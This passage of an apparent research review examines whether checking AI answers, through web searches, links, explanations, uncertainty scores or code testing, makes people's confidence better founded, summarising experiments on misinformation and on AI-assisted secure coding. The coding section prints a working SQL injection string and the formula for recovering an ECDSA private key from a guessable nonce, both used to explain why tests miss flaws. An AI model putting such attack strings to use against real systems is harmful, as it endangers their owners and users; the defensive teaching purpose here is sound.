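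These results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 study, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model did alone. Bowman's team thought that careful questioning of the model had helped. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Each extra message went with a 7% drop in the odds of being right. In a replication with a stronger model, the drop was 15%.

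They suggest that people often succeeded with a much simpler strategy: answering the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This involves no real checking, and it helps only as long as people can answer questions that the model gets wrong. The figures don't show that asking the model more questions did any harm, since people probably talked to it for longer about the test questions they found difficult. On a second test, about long stories that people had too little time to read, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

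### Searching to check false news

The closest parallel outside AI is a set of five experiments on false news. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked Americans to judge popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the correct answer. Participants could call an article's central claim true, call it false or misleading, or say they could not tell.

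In two of the experiments, the researchers randomly chose some people to search online before judging an article. In the other three, everyone judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who rated an article as true.

| Experiment | Comparison | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People asked to search against people not asked | +5.7 | +7.2 |
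| 2 | Same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As 2, at least three months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | As 2, articles about COVID-19 only | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | People required to search on Google against people not asked | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first four experiments, searching made people 18% to 22% more likely to believe a false article. In experiment 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated the article false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had rated it true switched to "false".

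The two designs make up for each other's weaknesses. In Experiments 2 to 4, nobody rated an article twice without searching in between, which is also a flaw in the study by Recchia's team. Experiments 1 and 5 found the same effect without relying on a second rating.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, but it did little to help people tell them from false ones. In experiments 1 and 5, belief in true articles rose somewhat more than belief in false ones, while in the other three it rose less. That may be partly because most people already believed true stories from mainstream outlets, which left less room for an increase. Belief in true stories from little-trusted sites rose much more, by 8 to 12 points in experiments 2 to 4. People seem to have distrusted an unfamiliar source, found similar coverage elsewhere and concluded that the story was true. The same reasoning can mislead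 them when other sites have copied a false story.

These experiments measured what people believed, not how confident they were in their judgement. Suppose everyone thinks a false article is 45% likely to be true, and so does not call it true. They then run a check that catches 40% of false articles and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. The 60% who find nothing wrong should raise their estimate to 55%, and might now call the article true, although everyone has weighed the evidence correctly. A rise in the share of believers therefore counts against the check, but it doesn't prove that people misread the evidence. Aslett and colleagues also used a seven-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", which is closer to a confidence rating. Ratings of false articles rose by about a quarter of a point in experiments 2 to 4, but the rises in experiments 1 and 5 were not statistically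 significant.

The low agreement among the fact-checkers is another reason for caution. They scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers kept only the false articles that would still have been rated false if one fact-checker had changed their verdict, the effect stayed in the same direction, but it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they tested this way.

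### Searches that correct false beliefs

Other experiments have found that searching online reduces belief in false claims. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki, 2021) reports an experiment on a widespread false claim in Japan, that more than 20% of people on welfare are Zainichi Koreans (long-term Korean residents). The true figure is about 1.7%. Some participants searched for up to ten minutes to find out whether the claim was true, while a comparison group searched for information about an unrelated claim on online shopping. Afterwards, 26% of those who had checked the welfare claim believed it, compared with 38% of the comparison group. About half of the people who had signed up did not finish, but the two groups were similar in background.

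The improvement came from the people most inclined to believe the claim. Among those with colder feelings towards South Korea, 50% of the comparison group believed it, against 26% of those who had looked it up. Among people with warmer feelings, searching made no detectable difference.

A second experiment, with 2,189 people, tested confirmation bias more directly. The researchers told one group to look for the information most agreeable to them, told another to look for the most accurate information, and gave a third the original instructions. In the comparison group, 43% believed the false claim. The figure was 36% with the original instructions, 33% among people seeking accuracy and 28% among people seeking agreeable information, who had the most encouragement to confirm what they already thought.

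Searching also helped in a laboratory study in Switzerland. Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, showed about 105 people a video containing misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, then let them look into it online for as long as they liked, which was about 17 minutes on average. After the search, their attitudes to vaccination were more positive, and their average rating of how believable the video was had fallen from 2.5 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. The evidence is weaker than in the Japanese experiments because everybody searched, and the video's influence might have worn off without the search. Also, 87% of participants were already vaccinated, so most had reason to doubt the video from the start.

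### What the search turned up

The results most likely differ because people found different information. The Japanese claim was about a single number that official statistics contradict, and most of the pages participants found informative were neutral and factual. Those who relied on pages hostile to Zainichi Koreans were more likely to adopt the false belief than to drop it. In the Swiss study, Kessler and Humprecht recorded the pages people read. About 8% contained a completely false claim and about 9% a half-truth.

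In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first ten Google results each person saw when checking a news article. Of the people checking a false article, 38% saw at least one site classed as unreliable by NewsGuard, a service in which journalists rate news outlets, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. The increase in belief in false articles appeared only among people who saw poorer results. Those whose results came entirely from very reliable sources were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched.

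When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of that gap came from Google returning the article itself, but when the researchers excluded the article, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One of the false articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among searches that included "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of the others did. Reputable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it mostly finds other sites telling the same story. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void.

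This evidence is limited because people chose their own search terms. Those who paste in a headline may be easier to convince for other reasons, such as having less experience online. A better test would randomly assign the results each person sees. Nahar and colleagues took a step in that direction by giving only some people search results alongside AI-written text.

Poor search results don't fully explain the effect. It hardly changed in experiment 3, when fact-checkers had had months to catch up, or in experiment 4, on the most heavily reported subject in the world at the time. The effect should have shrunk if a lack of reliable coverage were the only cause. Reliable results kept people from becoming more credulous, but didn't make them more sceptical than people who hadn't searched. A reputable page can cover the same topic without addressing the false claim. False and misleading articles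 also often contain some truth, which a search may confirm.

The law and surgery questions in the AI experiment probably posed the same difficulty. A participant could read several accurate pages about hearsay or a surgical condition, find that they matched much of what GPT-4 had written, and never reach the detail that made its conclusion wrong. But a dictionary could settle some of the Lojban questions. If this explanation is right, confidence in wrong answers should have risen less on questions that one good source could settle.

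Participants recorded their screens while they searched. These recordings might show whether people who grew surer of a wrong answer had come across contrary evidence and dismissed it, which would point to confirmation bias, or had never come across any. So far, Recchia and colleagues have used recordings from this project to try to train an AI to imitate the best researchers.

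## Experiments that give some people the means to check

Researchers can randomly give some people search results or links and show others only the AI's answer. The second group provides a baseline, so comparing the two groups can show how much confidence a check adds and whether accuracy rises with it.

### Search results, supplied or self-run

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 American adults nine general-knowledge questions each, with answers written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Three of the answers were right, three contained a minor error and three a major one. A control group of 191 people saw only the questions and answers. Another 192 also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question. The remaining 177 had to run a search themselves, starting from a pre-filled query, and upload a screenshot of the results. The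 researchers could tell from the screenshots that these participants had searched, but not how much they had read.

Everyone rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, and then their confidence in that rating, also from 1 to 5.

| Type of answer | Rating | Control | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Perceived accuracy | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Right | Confidence | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
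| Minor error | Perceived accuracy | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Minor error | Confidence | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Major error | Perceived accuracy | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Major error | Confidence | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

Supplied and self-run search results both lowered the ratings of wrong answers, with no detectable difference between the two. Only people who ran their own search also gave right answers higher ratings. Both kinds of results helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, widening the average gap between their ratings from about 0.6 points in the control group to 1.0 with supplied results and 1.1 with self-run searches.

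Confidence here means people's confidence in their own ratings. Someone who rates a wrong answer 1 out of 5 and feels certain is justifiably confident, so higher confidence on wrong answers is not necessarily a bad sign. Most of the increase was on right answers. Compared with the control group, people who searched for themselves were 0.41 points more confident in their ratings of right answers, while their increases on answers with minor and major errors were smaller and not statistically significant. Supplied results raised confidence on right answers by 0.18 points, which was only just significant.

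The results for minor errors are more worrying. Searching made people more suspicious of answers with these errors, but often not enough to reject them. People who ran their own search still rated these answers 3.42 on average, which is on the accurate side of the midpoint, and they were no less confident in their ratings than the control group.

These results are much better than those of Recchia and colleagues, whose participants became more confident in wrong answers after searching. The most likely reason is that the searches were more useful here. Nahar and colleagues found that about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, whether participants were given the results or ran the searches themselves. Recchia and colleagues had deliberately made the answers to their law and surgery questions hard to find.

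Since the two sets of results were equally good, their quality can't explain why people were more confident after searching for themselves. Nahar and colleagues suggest that searching gave people a sense of control. People may also have read more of what they found, which would explain why they rated right answers higher too. The experiment can't show whether people were more thorough or only felt that they were. One result suggests that feeling thorough and being thorough can differ, since people who said they enjoy thinking hard were more confident in their ratings of every type of answer but were better only at spotting major errors.

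### Links that people rarely open

Many chatbots give links and leave the reader to decide whether to open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such links with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, reading a response from a fictional AI called Theta before answering each one. The response was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links. Each person saw all eight combinations, randomly assigned to the questions. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search elsewhere, and the software recorded their clicks.

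The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so people's intuitions tended to be wrong. The table shows the accuracy of people's final answers and their confidence in them on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Confidence, AI right | Confidence, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
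| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations drew people towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, while links improved accuracy in both cases. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate and links made them more accurate, but each raised confidence by about half a point.

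Some of that confidence may have been justified, because it includes people who rejected the AI's wrong answer, but the averages limit how much. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the maximum confidence of 7, the 77% who accepted it when shown both an explanation and links must have averaged at least 5.2. That is above the overall average of 4.92 for wrong answers shown on their own. With links alone, those who accepted the wrong answer could have averaged as little as 4.7. The increase from links alone could therefore have come entirely from people who caught the error, but only if they were all completely certain.

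Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 31.8% with links alone to 23.1% with both, while their confidence rose slightly. This is discouraging for chatbots that give both links and explanations.

The links' effect on confidence also seems too large to come only from reading the sources. When the AI was right and gave no explanation, links raised average confidence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, but people opened one in only 28% of cases. If the links had raised confidence only in those cases, the average gain there would have had to be 3.4 points. The links probably also reassured people who never opened them. One participant wrote that answers with sources felt "more credible".

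In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed search answers generated by Google's AI to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults and randomly chose who saw references. References similarly increased trust in the answers, and broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones. The experiment measured trust and willingness to share the answers, not whether people could tell if they were right.

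People who opened a source in Kim and colleagues' experiment were more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they got 37.0% of questions right, compared with 24.2% when people had links but did not click. When the AI was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. The AI was right half the time, so an answer accepted after opening a source had about a 56% chance of being right, compared with 50% for one accepted without opening a source. That is a small gain, although the questions were unusually misleading and people had only three sources to choose from.

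The comparison is also less reliable than the others, because people chose whether to open the links. Those who did may have been more careful, or may already have doubted the answer. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could.

In a smaller preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions, then asked them to try the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or a challenge to the answer. Over 47 repeated attempts, confidence rose 19 times and fell eight times, but people changed their answer only three times, each time from wrong to right. Their reasons for feeling surer included seeing sources and seeing ChatGPT repeat itself. The study was too small to establish how common this is, and nobody repeated a question without the extra prompts.

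### Showing how uncertain the AI is

A chatbot can also show how unsure it is, so that people know when to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans, nearly all of them graduates, eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Every group could open links and use a Google search box, so the experiment randomised only the prompt to check. The researchers logged the links people opened and the searches they made.

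The scores did not improve accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% with no significant differences between groups. But scores for each step of the reasoning reduced checking. People who saw them clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers, at 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25.

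A score for the whole answer also lowered confidence, to 4.09, without significantly reducing checking, so seeing the AI's uncertainty probably made people less confident directly. The lower confidence of the people who checked less therefore doesn't show that the checks they skipped would have made them more confident without making them more accurate. Scores for individual words didn't significantly change confidence, but they made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67%.

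Villavicencio and colleagues measured people's confidence in the AI's answers separately from their confidence in their own final answers. In the group without scores, average confidence in the AI was 4.20 when it was right and 2.80 when it was wrong. People's confidence in their own final answers differed much less, at 4.48 and 4.08, although their accuracy was 82% when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong. Each question had two possible answers, so 53% is close to guessing.

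So people often noticed that something was wrong with the AI's answer, but were not much less sure of their own answers. A study that measured only trust in the AI would have missed this. One participant reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. The questions were probably too hard for many participants to answer with the sources they found, even when they tried.

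### What makes a check informative

An explanation, like a web page, is useful as a check only if it could expose a mistake, so it has to contain something the reader can test.

*In Search of Verifiability* distinguishes whether an explanation helps people check an AI's answer from whether it truthfully describes how the AI reached that answer. A list of the numerical weights in a large statistical model may describe its workings exactly, but nobody could use it to check a prediction. An explanation that has little to do with the AI's process can still help people if it lets them confirm the answer.

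When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can see that the answer is wrong with simple arithmetic. Across the experiment, people got 30% of questions right when a wrong answer came with a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so other features of those three questions may account for some of the difference.

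The effort of checking also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined when an AI's two best suggestions helped people and when they misled them, and found that the main pattern concerned how much effort it took to verify them. Some suggestions helped by pointing people to the relevant part of a text, where they could then verify the answer.

### Measuring whether explanations expose errors

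In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this quality "error verifiability" and propose a way to measure it. Raters judge whether an answer is correct, once from the answer alone and once with the AI's explanation. The researchers sort the results into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the judgement without the explanation was right. For each group, they calculate the share of judgements made with the explanation that were correct, then average the four shares.

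Giving each group equal weight stops raters from scoring well just by trusting an AI that is usually right. A rater who accepts every answer scores 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones, which averages to 50%.

The table compares two models on school mathematics problems. OLMo2-7B is small, and DeepSeek-V3 is much larger and more accurate.

| AI's answer | Judgement without the explanation | Correct with OLMo2-7B's explanation | Correct with DeepSeek-V3's explanation |
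|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrongly accepted | 47% | 7% |
| Wrong | Rightly rejected | 72% | 26% |
| Right | Wrongly rejected | 89% | 95% |
| Right | Rightly accepted | 96% | 99% |
| **Error verifiability** | | **76%** | **57%** |
| **Accuracy of the model** | | **75%** | **96%** |

DeepSeek-V3 made far fewer mistakes, but its explanations were much less helpful for spotting them. Even raters who had rejected one of its wrong answers without the explanation rejected it only 26% of the time with the explanation.

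Zhu and colleagues found the same general pattern, with exceptions, across seven models and five sets of questions. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and had the highest verifiability score of the seven, 83%. So a more accurate model can also give explanations that expose its errors, but it does not reliably do so.

Most of the raters were small AI models, which could reason briefly before judging an answer without an explanation but not before judging one with an explanation. Some of the drop on wrong answers may therefore come from less reasoning, not from persuasive explanations. A strong model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. The AI raters agreed moderately with 19 students on 40 mathematics problems. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one.

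Changing the style of the explanations to numbered steps, formal language or shorter text did not reliably help. On school mathematics, all three changes lowered the score for each of the three models tested, and elsewhere the effects were small and mixed. Rewriting the models' least confident answers to sound uncertain also did little, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

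Two methods that added information worked better. In the first, reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares an answer with several other attempts at the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the original explanation to point out the doubtful steps. This raised verifiability by 2 to 8 percentage points on mathematics but did not consistently help on factual questions. Comparing attempts will not reveal a mistake that all of them contain.

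The second method, oracle-rephrase, splits an explanation into separate claims and asks a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. Another model then rewrites the explanation with notes beside the doubtful claims. This raised verifiability on factual questions by 3 to 9 points. But the reader then depends on the fact-checking model, which can also be wrong. Neither method changes the final answer, and the study did not measure how confident people felt.

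### Evidence without a verdict

An AI fact-checker can pass on the evidence it finds without giving its own verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Their fact-checker searched the web, picked out exact quotations, explained what they implied and judged whether the sentence was accurate. Over 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people working without it.

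The researchers concentrated on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure. It was right on only 60.5% of them, and people did better. The researchers then tested nine ways of showing people the fact-checker's work, each with a separate group, and compared them with a tenth group who worked without it. The groups averaged 72 people, and everyone could search the web.

Only one of the nine significantly improved overall accuracy. It showed people the search results and selected quotations, without the reasoning or verdict, and they were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% without help. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw the evidence scored 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% scored without help.

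Showing people the reasoning and verdict along with the quotations raised accuracy more when the fact-checker was right, to between 84% and 86%. But it made people significantly less accurate when the fact-checker was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. The quotations probably remained useful even when the fact-checker had drawn the wrong conclusion from them, because people could still draw the right one.

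The case for showing evidence alone is promising but not yet strong. The researchers tried nine displays, so even if none of them worked, they had up to about a one-in-five chance of seeing an overall result this significant. In a later round, after the pool of participants had gained practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with its verdict and confidence score made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each rating but did not analyse the replies, so it is unknown whether people who saw only the evidence were appropriately confident as well as more often right.

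### When checking earns its confidence

Of these four experiments, only the one by Nahar and colleagues can show how running a search affected people's confidence, because it randomly assigned people to search and required them to do it. Kim and colleagues randomised who saw links but only observed who opened them. Jain and colleagues randomised what an assistant displayed, and Villavicencio and colleagues randomised uncertainty scores, but in both cases people decided for themselves how much further to check.

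Most research on AI errors does not examine whether people check the answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, and between attempting a check and succeeding at one. They class all 18 studies in their table as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification. If a study measures only reliance and people accept fewer wrong answers after a warning, they may have checked more successfully or may just have become warier of all answers.

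According to the review, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer in a 2025 experiment with 400 participants. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but they generally did not help people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. In some groups, people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after ignoring it when they should have listened.

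Most of the confidence people gained from checking was justified in the experiment where nearly every search turned up a correct answer. Much less of it was justified where people saw links but did not open them, or read an explanation that made a wrong answer more convincing. Effort alone was not enough, since people who could search freely for answers to hard medical questions still did little better than chance when the AI was wrong. Even with good search results, many people missed small errors.

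## Programming experiments on secure code

Unlike most people, programmers can check AI output by running it. They can easily see when code crashes or returns the wrong answer. Security flaws are harder to notice, because insecure code usually works well until somebody attacks it. A programmer can therefore test a program thoroughly, see it pass, and learn almost nothing about whether it is safe.

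### The 2022 experiment with Codex

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared in 2022, reports the best-known experiment on AI and secure code. The researchers recruited 54 people and randomly assigned them to work with or without an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. After excluding those who failed a screening question or quit, they had results from 47 people, 33 with the assistant and 14 without. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Everyone had up to two hours and could run their code and search the internet.

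The five tasks were to encrypt a text, sign a message digitally, open files only from one permitted folder, add a student to a database, and convert a number to text with commas. Two raters assessed the security of every solution, and participants rated how secure they thought their own solutions were. In the table, each group's percentages don't add up to 100 because some solutions fell between secure and insecure, and the raters could not grade others.

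| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI | Insecure, with AI | Insecure, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Signing | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Permitted folder | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Number to text | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

People with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks, but the group without AI was so small that each person accounts for 7 percentage points of its results. Simple comparisons gave significant differences on some tasks, such as the share of insecure encryption solutions (p = 0.017). When Perry and colleagues adjusted for people's experience and the number of tests, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task. Across all five tasks, it roughly halved the estimated odds of a secure solution (p = 0.056, just above the usual significance threshold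 of 0.05).

The database result is uncertain because Perry and colleagues give two different figures for the people without AI. They write that 7% of this group left their code open to the standard attack on databases, significantly fewer than the 36% with AI. But their own breakdown of the grades, as in the table above, puts the figure at 21%. With 21%, the same statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the difference is not statistically significant.

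### How sure people were of insecure code

Perry and colleagues found that on every task, people with the AI assistant rated their solutions more secure on average than people without it did. People who wrote insecure encryption solutions rated them 3.5 on average if they had the assistant and 2.0 if they did not.

Only two people without AI wrote an insecure encryption solution, so the 2.0 is the average of two ratings, or of six if it includes solutions that the raters graded partially secure. Perry and colleagues do not report a significance test for any of the self-ratings. The difference went the same way on all five tasks, which is better evidence than the size of the gap on one of them, although the same 47 people produced all five results.

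Within the AI group, people who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure code. On the folder task, those with insecure solutions rated their trust in it at 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions. This doesn't show that trust caused the flaws, because people who know more about security may both distrust the assistant and write safer code. On most tasks, participants with security experience copied less of the assistant's output.

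### Access to AI is not the same as checking

Other papers often state Perry and colleagues' result more firmly than the data allow. For example, *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as people writing significantly less secure code with AI while believing it to be more secure. Perry and colleagues describe it the same way in their abstract, but the pooled effect on security narrowly missed significance and nobody tested the difference in belief.

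A bigger problem is citing the experiment as evidence that checking AI output inflates confidence. Perry and colleagues randomised access to the assistant, but they didn't randomise testing, which both groups could do.

Some participants' comments suggest that the AI group's extra confidence came before any testing. One trusted the assistant because "it used library functions". Another, who was weak at JavaScript, assumed the assistant knew more about the language than they did. A third wrote, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

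### A test that passes either way

Participant 1008 did check the code the assistant wrote for a function that signs messages. It crashed because it was missing a library import. The participant worked this out from the error message, added the import, wrote some tests and submitted the solution after the tests passed, but it still had a security flaw.

The usual flaw on this task was an unsafe source of random numbers. (Perry and colleagues call 1008's solution insecure, though their grading scheme counts this flaw as only "partially secure".) A digital signature proves that a message came from the holder of a private key. The method in this task, ECDSA, needs a new secret random number, k, for every signature. If d is the private key and z is a number computed from the message, the signature consists of a number r, which depends on k, and a number s:

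s = (z + r × d) ÷ k

All the arithmetic is modulo a large number that everyone knows. Anyone who can guess k can rearrange the formula to find the private key, and then sign whatever they like in the owner's name:

d = (s × k − z) ÷ r

The obvious test is to sign a message and verify the signature with the matching public key. The formulas work for any k, so the test passes even when k is easy to guess and the code is therefore unsafe. It does show that the function produces valid signatures, which may be why it feels like a proper check.

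The database task has a flaw that is easier to see. Participant 1042 copied a function from the assistant that builds a database command by joining pieces of text. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
"INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"
```

For a 20-year-old student called Ana, the command ends in `VALUES ('Ana', 20)` and adds her correctly. But suppose someone enters `x', 0); DROP TABLE STUDENTS; --` as the name. The command becomes:

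```
INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('x', 0); DROP TABLE STUDENTS; --', 20)
```

The apostrophe after the x ends the name early, so the database treats what follows as instructions. It adds a student called x and then, if it accepts several commands at once, deletes the table. The two hyphens mark the rest as a comment, so the database ignores it. This attack is called SQL injection. The standard defence is a prepared statement, in which the program sends the command with placeholders for the name and age and supplies the values separately. The database then stores the name as text, whatever it contains.

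The table shows what happens when a programmer tests both versions by adding a student and looking for the new row.

| Name entered | Joined text | Prepared statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Passes | Passes |
| O'Brien | Fails, because the apostrophe breaks the command | Passes |
| The attack above | Fails | Passes |

Ten passing tests with names like Ana provide no evidence about whether the code is vulnerable to injection. One test with a name that contains an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, exposes the flaw, even if the programmer wasn't testing for injection.

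*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends checking whether tests can catch a particular mistake by making the mistake on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. Here the programmer would replace the prepared statement with a query built by joining text. If every test still passes, the tests offer no protection against injection. But the method only helps with flaws the programmer thinks of trying, and someone who had thought of SQL injection would probably have used a prepared statement anyway.

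### Passing tests and severe flaws

An experiment at New York University allows a rough estimate of how much basic tests reveal about security. For *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues asked 58 students to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. The students had two weeks and a set of basic tests. Three of the researchers then read every submission to look for security weaknesses.

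Functions that passed the basic tests had just over two severe weaknesses each on average. That was no lower than the average for all the functions that compiled, and the same was true of most of the 11 functions individually. One student's function passed its basic tests but could write past the end of the memory set aside for it, though only if somebody entered a very long item name. That weakness is at the top of a widely used list of the most dangerous ones.

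The experiment mainly compared students with and without AI. A random half got suggestions from a smaller Codex model. On average, their code had fewer severe weaknesses per line than the other students' code. Sandoval and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than 10% (p = 0.04), but could not quite do so when they counted only functions that passed the tests (p = 0.06). In the AI group, students wrote 60% of the code and 63% of the weaknesses, so the model's code was about as flawed as their own.

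This contradicts Perry's results less than it seems to. Perry's only C task, converting a number to text, was also the only task where people with AI wrote more secure solutions than people without it. The effect may depend on the language and the task. Sandoval and colleagues did not ask students how secure they thought their code was, so their experiment can't show whether AI made the students overconfident.

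In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 participants, mostly graduate students, each solve one problem with GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, and another without it. On the easier problem, the median security score was 82 out of 100 in both conditions. On the harder one, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, but the difference was not significant.

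People who tackled the harder problem without Copilot were also less confident that their solution was secure. Confidence and security therefore rose and fell together, whereas Perry and colleagues found that they moved in opposite directions. The groups were small, so either result could be a fluke. But if the experiment had reported only the self-ratings, Copilot would have seemed to cause false confidence, even though its users may have written slightly more secure code.

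### Just as sure without AI

The most recent of these experiments is also the most informative about confidence. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each completed two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. The tasks were to open a secure connection to a server and to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers told all the developers that their solutions would be judged on security as well as on whether they worked.

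With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers wrote working code for the harder Gmail task, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But when Mousavi and colleagues examined every solution that worked or nearly worked, they found that none was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

On the connection task, all 44 developers left out the check that the server's certificate belongs to the server they meant to reach. Without that check, an attacker who holds a valid certificate for some other site can impersonate the server. A developer who tests the program by connecting to the right server won't notice the omission, because the connection works either way.

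After each task, the developers said how far they agreed that they had solved it securely.

| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection task: agreed it was secure | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Gmail task: agreed it was secure | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Both tasks: agreed it was secure | 31 of 44 | 31 of 44 |
| Both tasks: disagreed | 3 of 44 | 8 of 44 |

Seven in ten participants were wrong about the security of their own code, with or without Copilot, and Mousavi and colleagues found that Copilot had no significant effect on these answers. Fewer participants recognised that their code was insecure when they had used Copilot, but part of that difference may come from the Gmail task, where many of those working without it had no working solution to be confident in.

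This comparison weakens the claim that AI causes the overconfidence, because it shows that professionals can be just as wrong about code they write themselves. Of the 44 developers with Copilot, 31 were sure that their insecure code was secure, and a researcher who studied only that group might well have blamed Copilot. The result fits what Klemmer and colleagues heard in interviews with 27 software professionals, who generally distrusted AI suggestions and checked them much as they would check code from a person. If those checks miss a flaw in human code, they will miss it in AI code too.

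The experiment is inconclusive. With 44 answers in each condition, the result is compatible with a true difference of nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. The standard was also strict enough to count a solution with one omission as insecure, just like one with six, so people may have been right that their code was reasonably safe by the standards of their trade. Nobody wrote a fully secure solution, so the experiment can't show whether developers would have been more confident in secure code than in insecure code.

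AI may really have made Perry's participants overconfident. Most were students, and people who can't judge a piece of code may be easier to impress than professional programmers. In the Gmail task, AI may have made programmers feel safer by getting more of their code working, if they judge security by whether code works. That wouldn't explain Perry's encryption task, where fewer people with AI than without it wrote a correct solution (67% against 79%), but those with AI still felt more confident that their code was secure.

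### Asking the AI to review its own code

Only two of Mousavi's 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked it to review the Gmail code "from a security perspective" and received several sensible recommendations, including one to store credentials securely, but ended the task without acting on any of them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert, and its first answer contained all three flaws the researchers found on the connection task. When the developer asked it to double-check, it corrected one.

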